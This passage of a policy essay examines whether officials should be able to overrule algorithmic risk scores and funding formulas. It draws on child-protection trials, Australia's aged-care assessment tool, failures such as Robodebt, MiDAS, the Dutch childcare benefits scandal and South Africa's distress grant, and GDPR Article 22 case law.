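The strongest evidence for letting officials overrule a score comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children reported to child protection services. On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and agreed to investigate about 30 percent of the families. For a random selection of households, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the county would remove the child from home within two years.

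The model used the family's history but not the new allegation, partly because the text of new reports never reached the state's servers. Only the workers knew about the new allegation. Managers encouraged the workers to look at the score but did not require it, and the teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of cases.

Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Having the score available reduced admissions for injuries by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the score had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. The evidence is slightly stronger for an index that combines six kinds of hospital visit, including those related to drugs and self-harm. The share of children with the most extreme values on this index fell from 1.5 to 0.6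 percent, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

The teams chose different families to investigate than before, but no more families overall and no more of those with high scores, so they did not get these results by obeying the score. Investigators found an injury on about 11 percent of the children they checked when the team had the score, compared with 6 percent when it did not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also had fewer serious hospital visits afterwards.

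When teams had the score, they wrote more in their notes about siblings, custody, and changes in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score helped because workers no longer had to piece together a long history and could concentrate on what the new allegation meant in light of it. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to think about the family's past.

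Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children with similar risk, but this gap nearly disappeared when teams had the score. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had only about two dozen. Differences in harm between richer and poorer children, and between ethnic groups, also appeared to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result because of a software error.

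Grimon and Mills could not base decisions on the score alone, because state law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the score is low. Instead, they calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They favoured the score by assuming that no child would have been worse off without an investigation that workers had carried out. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, teams with the score still did slightly better than the score alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's claim that people and algorithm together would outperform automation is plausible but unproven. Using the score alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did.

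The main results depend on hospital visits being a good measure of abuse and neglect. The comparison with the score alone also depends on the assumption that an investigation would help every child equally. That score doesn't use any information about the allegation, so the comparison provides little evidence about a system that could read the report.

### Two more child protection studies

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, in which supervisors in Northampton County received a score for some of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors acted more forcefully on high scores. Foster care placements and services increased for children at the highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the score did not seem to widen racial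 disparities.

The number of later reports is a weaker measure of harm than hospital records. A child in foster care no longer lives with the reported family, so reports may fall whether or not the child is better off. Grimon and Mills found no clear change in new reports, although injuries fell, and they consider these reports an imperfect measure of children's welfare.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found much smaller effects in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, the county's software could show the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones, so the researchers compared the two using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. The score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and to use a less intrusive process more often, but it made no difference in high-risk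 cases, and its effects faded over time. The comparison assumes that the difference between morning and afternoon decisions would have stayed the same without the score. If workers applied what they learned in the morning to afternoon cases, the study would underestimate the effect.

Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so she has an interest in such tools succeeding, but her study with Haim shows that such a tool may change little. The fading of the effect resembles what happened in Kentucky and Virginia. An agency that evaluates a score after six months may be measuring an effect that will not last.

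### Why do the results differ?

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Angelova and her colleagues compared judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations, while the Colorado trial compared workers who had a score with workers who did not. A score can improve officials' decisions even if most of their overrides are mistakes, because it may help them when they follow it. The Dane County result is compatible with the finding that 90 percent of judges override badly, since its one judge may have been among the other 10 percent. The two courts also used different tools.

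Whether an official should be able to overrule a score depends on which is right more often when they disagree, not on which is more accurate overall. Suppose a score is right in 750 of 1,000 cases, and a judge working alone would be right in 700. If the judge follows the score except in 40 cases where they have information it leaves out, and is right in 30 of those, the final decisions will be right in 770 cases, more than either would get right alone. But if the judge overrides the score in 200 cases and is right in only 80, the total falls to 710.

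Officials are more likely to be right in disputed cases when they have useful information that the score lacks. The child protection workers in Colorado had the allegation, and they knew that the score didn't include it. Judges also have information that a score lacks, but they may find it harder to tell what matters. A defendant's manner in court, for example, may not predict anything. Teamwork may also have helped in Colorado, because a worker who wanted to depart from the score had to persuade their colleagues. Grimon and Mills found signs that larger teams made fairer decisions with the score, but the county did not assign team sizes at random.

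Officials may also have to decide something the score doesn't predict. The Colorado score estimated how likely a child was to end up in foster care, while workers had to decide whether an investigation would help. Of the children with the highest scores, 30 percent had already been investigated in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little. A worker who instead investigates a child with a lower score and a new bruise may be making the better decision, even if the worker accepts both predictions.

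Outcome data are incomplete in both courts and child protection. Random assignment still lets researchers compare officials with and without a score. They can't fully determine what the score would have achieved alone, because the official's decision changed or hid the outcome in some of the disputed cases. No score had the final say in any of these studies.

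## What happens when officials are forbidden to overrule the system?

Since November 1, 2025, an algorithm has set older Australians' funding level for long-term care at home, and the officials who assess them are not allowed to change the result. The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a questionnaire that an assessor fills in about the older person. The algorithm turns the answers into one of eight funding levels under the Support at Home programme. If the result is level 3, an assessor who thinks the person needs level 4 must still recommend level 3.

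The IAT's algorithm uses fixed rules and regression equations to add up weighted facts about a person, unlike a modern learning system. The health department built it on about 22,000 assessments and insists that it is rule-based and not AI, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also calls it a rules-based algorithm. The case is therefore not evidence of how well newer AI systems judge people's needs. It is relevant here because assessors used to be able to override the algorithm and lost that power, and the department has released papers about how that happened.

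### From the home visit to the funding level

Clinical assessors carry out comprehensive assessments, and non-clinical assessors can assess people for home support, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). They enter the answers in a web portal or an app, or write them on paper and type them in later. The tool fills in some answers from an earlier screening. It also contains 11 clinically validated tests for areas such as memory, mobility and depression, and the assessor uses those relevant to the person's situation.

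The algorithm then works through three layers, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) describes in papers released under freedom of information law. The first covers what the person is able to do. The second covers how well the person's needs are already met, so a man whose daughter cooks for him every evening may have fewer unmet needs than an equally frail neighbour who lives alone. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complicated than that of other people with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers but not the regression equations, which belong to the third.

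The result is a Support at Home level, a place in a separate home support programme, or a finding that the person qualifies for neither. A second algorithm determines how urgent a Support at Home case is.

An official called an assessment delegate then formally makes the final decision, but the law requires delegates to classify people by the criteria in the rules, and the department reads those criteria as allowing only the level the algorithm gives. Assessors keep some influence, because recording that a woman cannot get out of bed without help may change her level. But once the facts are in the system, officials' opinions about how much care the person needs make no difference.

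If an entry was wrong, the delegate can request a correction within 42 days. An older person who disagrees with the level can ask the department in writing for a review within 28 days of receiving the decision. A reviewer who applies the same rules can correct a factual mistake, but presumably can't raise a level just because it seems too low. This is very close to the fifth way of dividing a decision, in which nobody in the agency may change the result.

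### How assessors lost the override

The tool originated with a royal commission, a type of public inquiry, which recommended in February 2021 that Australia replace its separate aged-care assessments with a single process. In April 2023 the department began a three-month trial of the IAT that produced 22,002 assessments. It then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data was good enough to build a classification system on.

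At that point the department had not decided whether people would keep the final say. Taylor Fry understood that further testing would settle "the extent to which a human decision-maker retains final responsibility". For its first year, the system would run alongside funding decisions without determining them, and Taylor Fry called such a trial period prudent. Its review mainly considered whether the data was fit for that use. The review's scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to do without a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also did not examine the modelling, and it urged the department to validate the data further before acting on Taylor Fry's opinions.

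The review found little data for some of the tests. Assessors had used the tests for depression and for two kinds of incontinence on fewer than 3 percent of people, or at most about 660 people per test. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for those tests. In the first half of the trial, assessors also rarely used the memory and thinking tests, one of which was designed for Indigenous Australians, until the department reminded them.

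HelloCare reports that in May 2025, official guidance still let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result. By mid-October, two weeks before a new Aged Care Act took effect, officials were exchanging notes on the override and drafting a message to staff. Assessors could still override the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another. The department scheduled the message for October 31, the day before the change, and also planned to phone the assessment organisations.

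Officials also prepared answers to likely questions. One question, which began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", was how anyone would know that the algorithm was right. Their answer was that the department had built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors would use their clinical judgement when filling in the form, and that the department would monitor the results. This does not answer the question, because a large sample makes the weights in a regression more precise but doesn't show that the resulting levels match what people need.

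The override button stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for the other programmes. The department planned to track its use from November 1 and take up any misuse with the assessment organisations through their contracts, though it promised to begin with a "supportive and educational approach". According to the Australian National Audit Office, these five-year contracts are worth $1.5 billion in total, so the organisations had a strong reason to make their staff comply.

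The department told the organisations that it was following clear legal guidance, because the rules did not permit any other level. That explains why assessors had to obey the rules, but not why the government wrote them without an exception. The released papers don't explain this either, and the department withheld its legal advice and much of the internal discussion.

### The government's reasons

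The department mainly argues that people with similar needs should get the same funding, and that if assessors could override the system, the amount could depend on which assessor visited. This is the usual argument for formulas over officials, and it has merit.

However, the ban makes only the last step consistent. Two assessors can watch the same man climb stairs and record different things. An assessor who expects the algorithm to give too low a result can also describe the person as slightly frailer than they are, just as Polish job centre clerks could change a profile by choosing a different reply from the menu. If assessors do this, the ban hides their disagreement and the department loses information, because an override comes with a written reason, while an exaggerated answer looks like any other. Exaggerated answers also distort the data used to improve the algorithm.

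The second argument is that money for aged care is limited. If assessors raised 10 percent of 100,000 people by one level, and each step cost $8,000 a year, the programme would need another $80 million a year or would have to leave other people waiting longer. An assessor visiting someone at home sees that person's needs but not those of the people in the queue, which is a good reason to limit upward overrides. It is a weaker reason to ban them, because the government could also control the cost by capping their number or requiring a second official to approve them.

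The department's third argument is that a human still carries out the assessment. This is true, and a skilled assessor will notice things that a form completed at home would miss. But the assessor can't act on what they notice, even if it matters, unless one of the form's questions covers it.

### Complaints and reviews

Critics soon found cases that looked wrong. Scarr's *Senate Speech* describes a person with motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses the body, who asked for more support and was assessed as needing less. In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister whether the reforms were "robo aged care", alluding to Robodebt, an automated welfare debt scheme that ended in scandal (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). By April the tool had drawn hundreds of complaints and concerns from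 assessors, families and advocacy groups, according to MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026).

Individual cases can't show how often the algorithm errs, and some involve several changes at once. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes a person with a brain tumour who went from level 3 of four under the old system to level 3 of eight under the new one, with far less support. The loss of support may come from the algorithm, the new scale or both.

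Rare diseases are still a plausible weak point. If one older person in 2,000 has a particular disease, 22,000 assessments will include about 11 people with it, too few for a regression to estimate their needs well. An assessor who knows the disease may be right to depart from the result, as in Meehl's example of the professor with a broken leg. But, as Meehl warned, experts tend to see more exceptions than there are.

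Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold. The ban on assessors adjusting results could have caused this increase by itself, even if the algorithm makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose 1,200 people a year get a result that seems too low. While assessors can adjust results, they raise 1,000 of these, and the other 200 people ask for a review. After the ban, all 1,200 ask for one, which is six times as many. The new programme and the publicity may also have led more people to complain.

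The share of reviews that succeed would not reveal the error rate either. People whose level is too high have no reason to ask for a review, and some whose level is too low will be too ill or too confused by the process to ask. If reviewers check only whether the department applied the rules correctly, they will also reject people for whom the rules produce the wrong level.

The rise suggests that the work of disputing a result has moved from assessors to the people they assess. An assessor who disagreed with the level could once change it while handling the case, but now a frail person or a relative has to notice the problem and write to the department within 28 days. This process would probably score only 1 out of 3 on Dedyaev's scale of appeals.

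### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the inquiry in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. The Ombudsman reported on October 26.

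According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors could not legally replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how answers led to results. The department had also not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. The first was that agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a way to seek review and publish their algorithms. The second was that there should be a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

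The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written to colleagues that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair, because anyone who has a regression equation can easily check it, but for the first 11 months the department did not publish the equations in the rules or anywhere else that satisfied its critics. On October 6, 2026, it published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that independent specialists could use it to recalculate people's results.

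In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to revise the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. But the Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many people had received a wrong one. The finding of unreasonable administration therefore concerns how the department ran and explained the system, and the algorithm could still be right most of the time.

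The Ombudsman recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of the algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

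The Senate sent the programme to a committee on November 4, 2025, three days after the programme began. The terms of reference on the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) page cover access, fees, prices and the effect on hospitals and care homes, but don't name the algorithm. The page gives the committee's reporting date as November 24, 2026. Liao also describes a Senate bill to restore human oversight. The brain tumour petition claims that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house.

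If the new route opens on time, 14 months will have passed between the ban and the first formal way to make an exception. An assessor with an override could have made an exception during the original assessment. This delay is a drawback of the ban however accurate the algorithm is, because a person in their eighties or nineties may not live long enough to benefit from a reform.

### Would assessors have done better?

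Nobody has published the figures that would show whether the override improved decisions. Suppose assessors would raise 100 of every 1,000 results by one level. If 70 of those people needed the higher level and 30 were already at the right one, banning the override would cause 40 more wrong results than allowing it. If those numbers were reversed, the ban would prevent 40 wrong results. The assessors' behaviour, the number of complaints and the anger of families could be much the same in both cases.

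Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* gives reasons to doubt the algorithm. Experts helped create it by estimating from people's answers how much support those people would need, and experts disagree with one another. No studies show how well these assessments predict which services people later use or how they fare. The article also argues that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that these errors compound.

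That last argument is only partly right. If each test were correct 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be correct for only 57 percent of people (0.95 to the power of 11). But assessors don't give everyone all 11 tests. A small error on one test changes the funding level only if the person was close to the boundary between two levels, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The error rate of the final result could be much lower than 43 percent, and it can't be calculated from the tests alone.

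Open Forum also suspects that the algorithm gives people systematically less than experts would. If so, overrides would be a poor remedy, because they would help only people whose assessors were willing to argue. Changing the formula would help everybody. Overrides are more useful for needs too unusual for any practical formula to cover. A ban on overrides does the most harm to people with such needs, who are easy to miss in averages over hundreds of thousands of assessments.

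The department could compare the assessors with the algorithm without giving assessors back the final say. Before they see the algorithm's result, assessors could record the level they would choose. Independent clinicians could then reassess a random sample of people without knowing either answer. This would show how often the algorithm is wrong, how often the assessor is wrong, and which is right when they disagree. Records from before November 2025, when assessors could still adjust results, might also help. They would show how often assessors made adjustments and in which direction, but not whether the adjustments were right.

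## Would a human check have prevented the best-known failures?

Four well-known failures are easier to judge than the aged-care algorithm because courts, inquiries or the agencies themselves later re-examined the cases. All four are known as cases of computers deciding without people, which is mostly accurate for Australia's Robodebt scheme and South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, and partly accurate for Michigan's unemployment fraud system. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials reviewed the files, but the harm still happened.

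### Robodebt

Australia's human services department developed Robodebt to save money, and the minister for social services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it was meant to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year, and it relied heavily on *income averaging*. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The department divided the year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

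Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work and claims benefits for the other half. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The worker earned nothing in the 13 fortnights on benefits, so $500 was the right amount. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which makes it look as if the worker earned $1,000 in each. On that income the benefit would be only $50. The department therefore claims an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total, even though the worker reported everything correctly.

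Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and people who move on and off benefits often don't have them. Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch between tax and benefit records usually asked the employer for pay details. Under the scheme, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier.

The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InQueensland (2023). It had expected to save A$4.7 billion, but the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. The government settled in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, after the victims' lawyers reopened the case with evidence from the Royal Commission.

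The scheme lasted because people defended it. It was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019 (Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). The Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". It found that public servants had shown little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and that there had been dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis.

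In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Bill Shorten, who became government services minister after a change of government, read out some of the commission's findings on his predecessors. The commission found that Stuart Robert had defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right", and that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had failed to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

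A caseworker who could ask for payslips would have cancelled the $5,850 debt in minutes. But one whose job was to check that the department had averaged the income correctly would have approved it, because the arithmetic was right. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme altogether, but for years they didn't.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 and let it decide fraud cases until August 2015. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked.

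MiDAS compared the benefits people had drawn with the wages their employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not report weekly earnings, the program spread the total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. This was Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would appear to have been earning while claiming. In one case, the agency found that a woman had earned exactly $733.45 in every week of a quarter. It demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so the finding may have been right, but identical weekly wages were weak evidence for it.

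The program then sent claimants a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they thought they were entitled to benefits. They had 14 days to reply if they received letters by post, or ten if they had gone paperless. The program treated a missed deadline as fraud by default. It also treated ticking "I needed the money" as fraud, even if the person denied having lied. MiDAS reviewed claims going back six years, so it wrote to many people who had long since stopped claiming, and the agency did not check whether their addresses were current. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, with interest of 1 percent a month, and the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages.

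After Michigan's unemployment agency switched off automatic fraud findings, it reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results separately for cases with and without an investigator.

| | Decided by the computer | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
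| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Reversed | 85% | 44% |

A better-known figure of 93 percent, which the Associated Press (2017) reported, comes from the first 22,427 cases reviewed.

The difference between 85 and 44 percent probably exaggerates how much the investigators helped. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. The reviewers also overturned every finding based only on a claimant's failure to reply, and the computer had probably made most of these. In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS was right that people had received benefits they shouldn't have, but wrong that they had intended to cheat. It could not determine whether a false statement was deliberate.

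Even so, 44 percent is a terrible error rate for decisions that involved a trained person. The main reason seems to be that investigators used the same bad rule. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported a reversal rate of 47.5 percent halfway through the review of these cases. In 72 percent of the reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Averaging accounts for about 34 of the 47.5 percentage points, and everything else for about 13. Some of the people whose wages were averaged may have committed fraud, because the agency dropped their cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were reluctant to do.

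Staff involvement could also mean very little. Employees who decided a case could use the same decision trees as the program. In one case, an employee swore that she had made the decision, but the computer log recorded the final steps as an automatic process that ran about four hours after someone opened the file. The agency once estimated that 14.8 percent of the fraud findings might have been automatic, but its own review classified 64 percent that way.

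Still, officials who were free to decide would probably have found less fraud. One of the contractors behind MiDAS recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant" to find fraud, because staff thought such a finding was too harsh on claimants. This reluctance may have let some real fraudsters off, but it was also a human check on the penalties.

Since August 2015, trained staff have decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The state refunded more than $20.8 million, and a court approved a further $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Claimants had less success against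 individual officials. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a federal appeals court ruled that two supervisors were immune because the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case had clearly made that procedure unlawful.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether the parents qualified. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications an official should review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past cases and gave people without Dutch citizenship a higher risk score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but nobody told them what had raised the scores.

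This arrangement involved a human but gave them little basis for disagreeing with the score. An official who knows that a score is high because of the applicant's nationality can discount it, but one who sees only the high score will probably assume that something is wrong and look for it. A year's worth of childcare contracts, invoices and bank transfers often contains a missing signature or a payment that doesn't match.

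Most of the harm came from how the authority treated these small errors. Suppose a family received €10,000 towards childcare that cost €11,000, but had proof of paying only €700 of its €1,000 share. A proportionate decision might have cost the family a few hundred euros. Under the authority's all-or-nothing approach, it had to repay all €10,000. The authority also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary payment plan. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost.

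People, not the risk model, selected some of the victims. A fraud team investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency, and stopped their benefits without first looking properly at each family's circumstances. These parents suffered much the same harm as those the model had selected.

One official did object. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, concluded in a memo that the authority had treated one such group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry, criticised ministers, tax officials, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. By then the authority had wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents.

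More officials working under the same rule, with the same unexplained scores, would therefore probably have sent out the same demands. An explanation of each score might have exposed the discrimination sooner, but the selected families would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to working-age adults with little or no income. About 8 million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). New rules in April 2022 required people to apply online. The social security agency, SASSA, uses automated checks to decide who qualifies each month.

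In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the Gauteng High Court in Pretoria describes two checks on grant applicants. One searches government records, including those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for signs of other income. The other looks at how much money came into the applicant's bank account that month, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) refuses the grant if it was more than R624. If the two checks disagree, the bank check prevails.

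Government records are often out of date, so someone who lost a job a year ago may still appear to have one. The bank check treats every deposit as income. If a woman with no earnings receives R700 from her sister towards their mother's funeral, she loses that month's grant. Applicants could appeal online, but the rules barred them from submitting evidence they had not given in their application. The government conceded in court that this made the appeal too narrow.

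In January 2025 the High Court found that both checks were unreasonable and unconstitutional. It ruled that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and ordered the government to accept applications at SASSA's offices and new evidence in appeals. It also found that the government was using the checks to limit the number of recipients and so the cost.

Estimates of how many people the checks wrongly exclude are rough. A 2021 report cited in the case put the number at 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35 percent, after officials told the researchers that the unemployment data was one to two years old. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the April 2022 rules took effect. The same rules lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the digital application process can't explain the whole fall, although the legal scholar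 Mark Gaffley attributes it to that process in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

The judge gave the government leave to appeal (GroundUp, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*), and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. It had not given judgment by November 25. The government's lawyer told the court that about 15 million people were on the system and that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). He accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. The other side's lawyer replied that there were a million appeals a month and 99 percent of them failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). As with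 the aged-care reviews, this rate doesn't show how many of the refusals were right.

Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that the system wrongly excludes people because, without human review, it does not account for how informal livelihoods work. An official could have asked the woman about her sister's R700, but the government insisted that all deposits counted as income, so an official who followed its instructions would have had to refuse her too. The High Court did not order officials to decide each case, and even objected that the rules gave officials "unfettered discretion" to resolve conflicts between the two checks.

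### What could an official have changed?

Whether a human check would have prevented these failures depends on the official's powers. Some officials can only confirm that the agency followed its own rule. Others can also ask for facts the system lacks, and a few can depart from the rule when it gives a bad result. The table shows what each power would probably have achieved, though nobody has tested this.

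| | Confirm that the rule was followed | Ask for missing facts | Depart from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The debt stands | Payslips cancel it | The official refuses to use averaging |
| MiDAS | The fraud finding stands | A phone call may reveal an honest mistake | The official drops the finding for lack of proof |
| Dutch childcare benefit | The family repays everything | Some missing receipts turn up | The family repays only part |
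| South African grant | The refusal stands | The agency corrects old records, but all deposits still count | The official ignores the R700 |

An official who only checked that the rule was followed would not have helped in any of these cases, because the rule itself was wrong, unlawful or far too harsh. Officials who asked for the facts would have prevented most of Robodebt's false debts and many of the fraud findings in Michigan. The Dutch families needed a better rule or an official who could depart from the existing one.

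All four governments also made people prove their innocence or their need. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 honest claimants, and 400 of them never see the letter or can't find the documents. If the agency treats silence as guilt, it will wrongly punish all 400, even if officials judge every reply perfectly. A human check helps these people only if the official has to find evidence before acting against them.

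Appeals did not correct most of Michigan's wrongful fraud findings. Claimants could appeal to a judge, but did so for only 4,955 of about 67,700 findings, or 7 percent. When the agency reviewed the rest, it reversed about 70 percent of them.

Officials can also limit the damage from a bad rule by being slow. Australia's welfare agency used to start roughly 20,000 debt investigations a year by hand. At its peak, Robodebt started about that many in a week. If staff had needed to investigate each case, income averaging would have harmed far fewer people before a court considered it, even if staff had never disagreed with the result.

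That slowness is also the South African government's best argument. If an official spends five minutes on a case and works 150 hours a month, checking all 15 million people on the system every month would take more than 8,000 officials. Spending 15 minutes on each of the million monthly appeals would take about 1,700. This would be expensive, but it is a much smaller task than the government's lawyer described. Those officials could correct many wrong refusals if the rules let them consider new evidence, though they would not help people who never appeal.

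## What does the law require of the human who decides?

In the four failures, officials could have prevented harm only if they had been free to ask for missing facts or depart from the rule. Few laws on automated decisions mention those powers, and most use some other test of whether a person is in charge. Depending on the law, a court may have to decide whether anyone took part in the decision, whether their involvement was meaningful, whether they could have overruled the system, whether a computer may make this kind of decision at all, or whether the official knew enough to rely on the system. The same arrangement can pass one test and fail another, and the result often determines what the person affected can demand.

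### Was the decision "solely" automated?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit meets this condition. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a ban, so it protects people even if they don't invoke the right.

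The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable measures to protect the person's rights. Governments mostly rely on the third, which allows a parliament to lift the ban for its own agencies by passing such a law.

The protection that remains is also weaker for government decisions. When a company relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not guarantee these rights when a law authorises the automated decision. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention among the safeguards for all automated decisions, but the preamble is not binding. Someone refused a bank loan may therefore have a firmer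 right to human review than someone refused a welfare benefit.

Because the ban covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by putting a person at the end of the process and calling the decision human. The CJEU narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it interpreted Article 22 for the first time. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman identified in court papers as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied her score, and she asked the agency what data it was based on. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept secret how it weighted the data. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

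In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision. This applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract with the person, the law firm Michalsons reports. A poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data law site. The Court also worried that people would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then have learned how the score worked, because the lender didn't know and SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would not have had to tell her.

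The ruling shifts the focus of European law from who formally has the final say towards who or what has it in practice, but the Court did not define "strongly". As with the police tools in Durham and Spain, a high rate of agreement between a lender's staff and the score would not show whether the staff rely on the score or reach the same view themselves.

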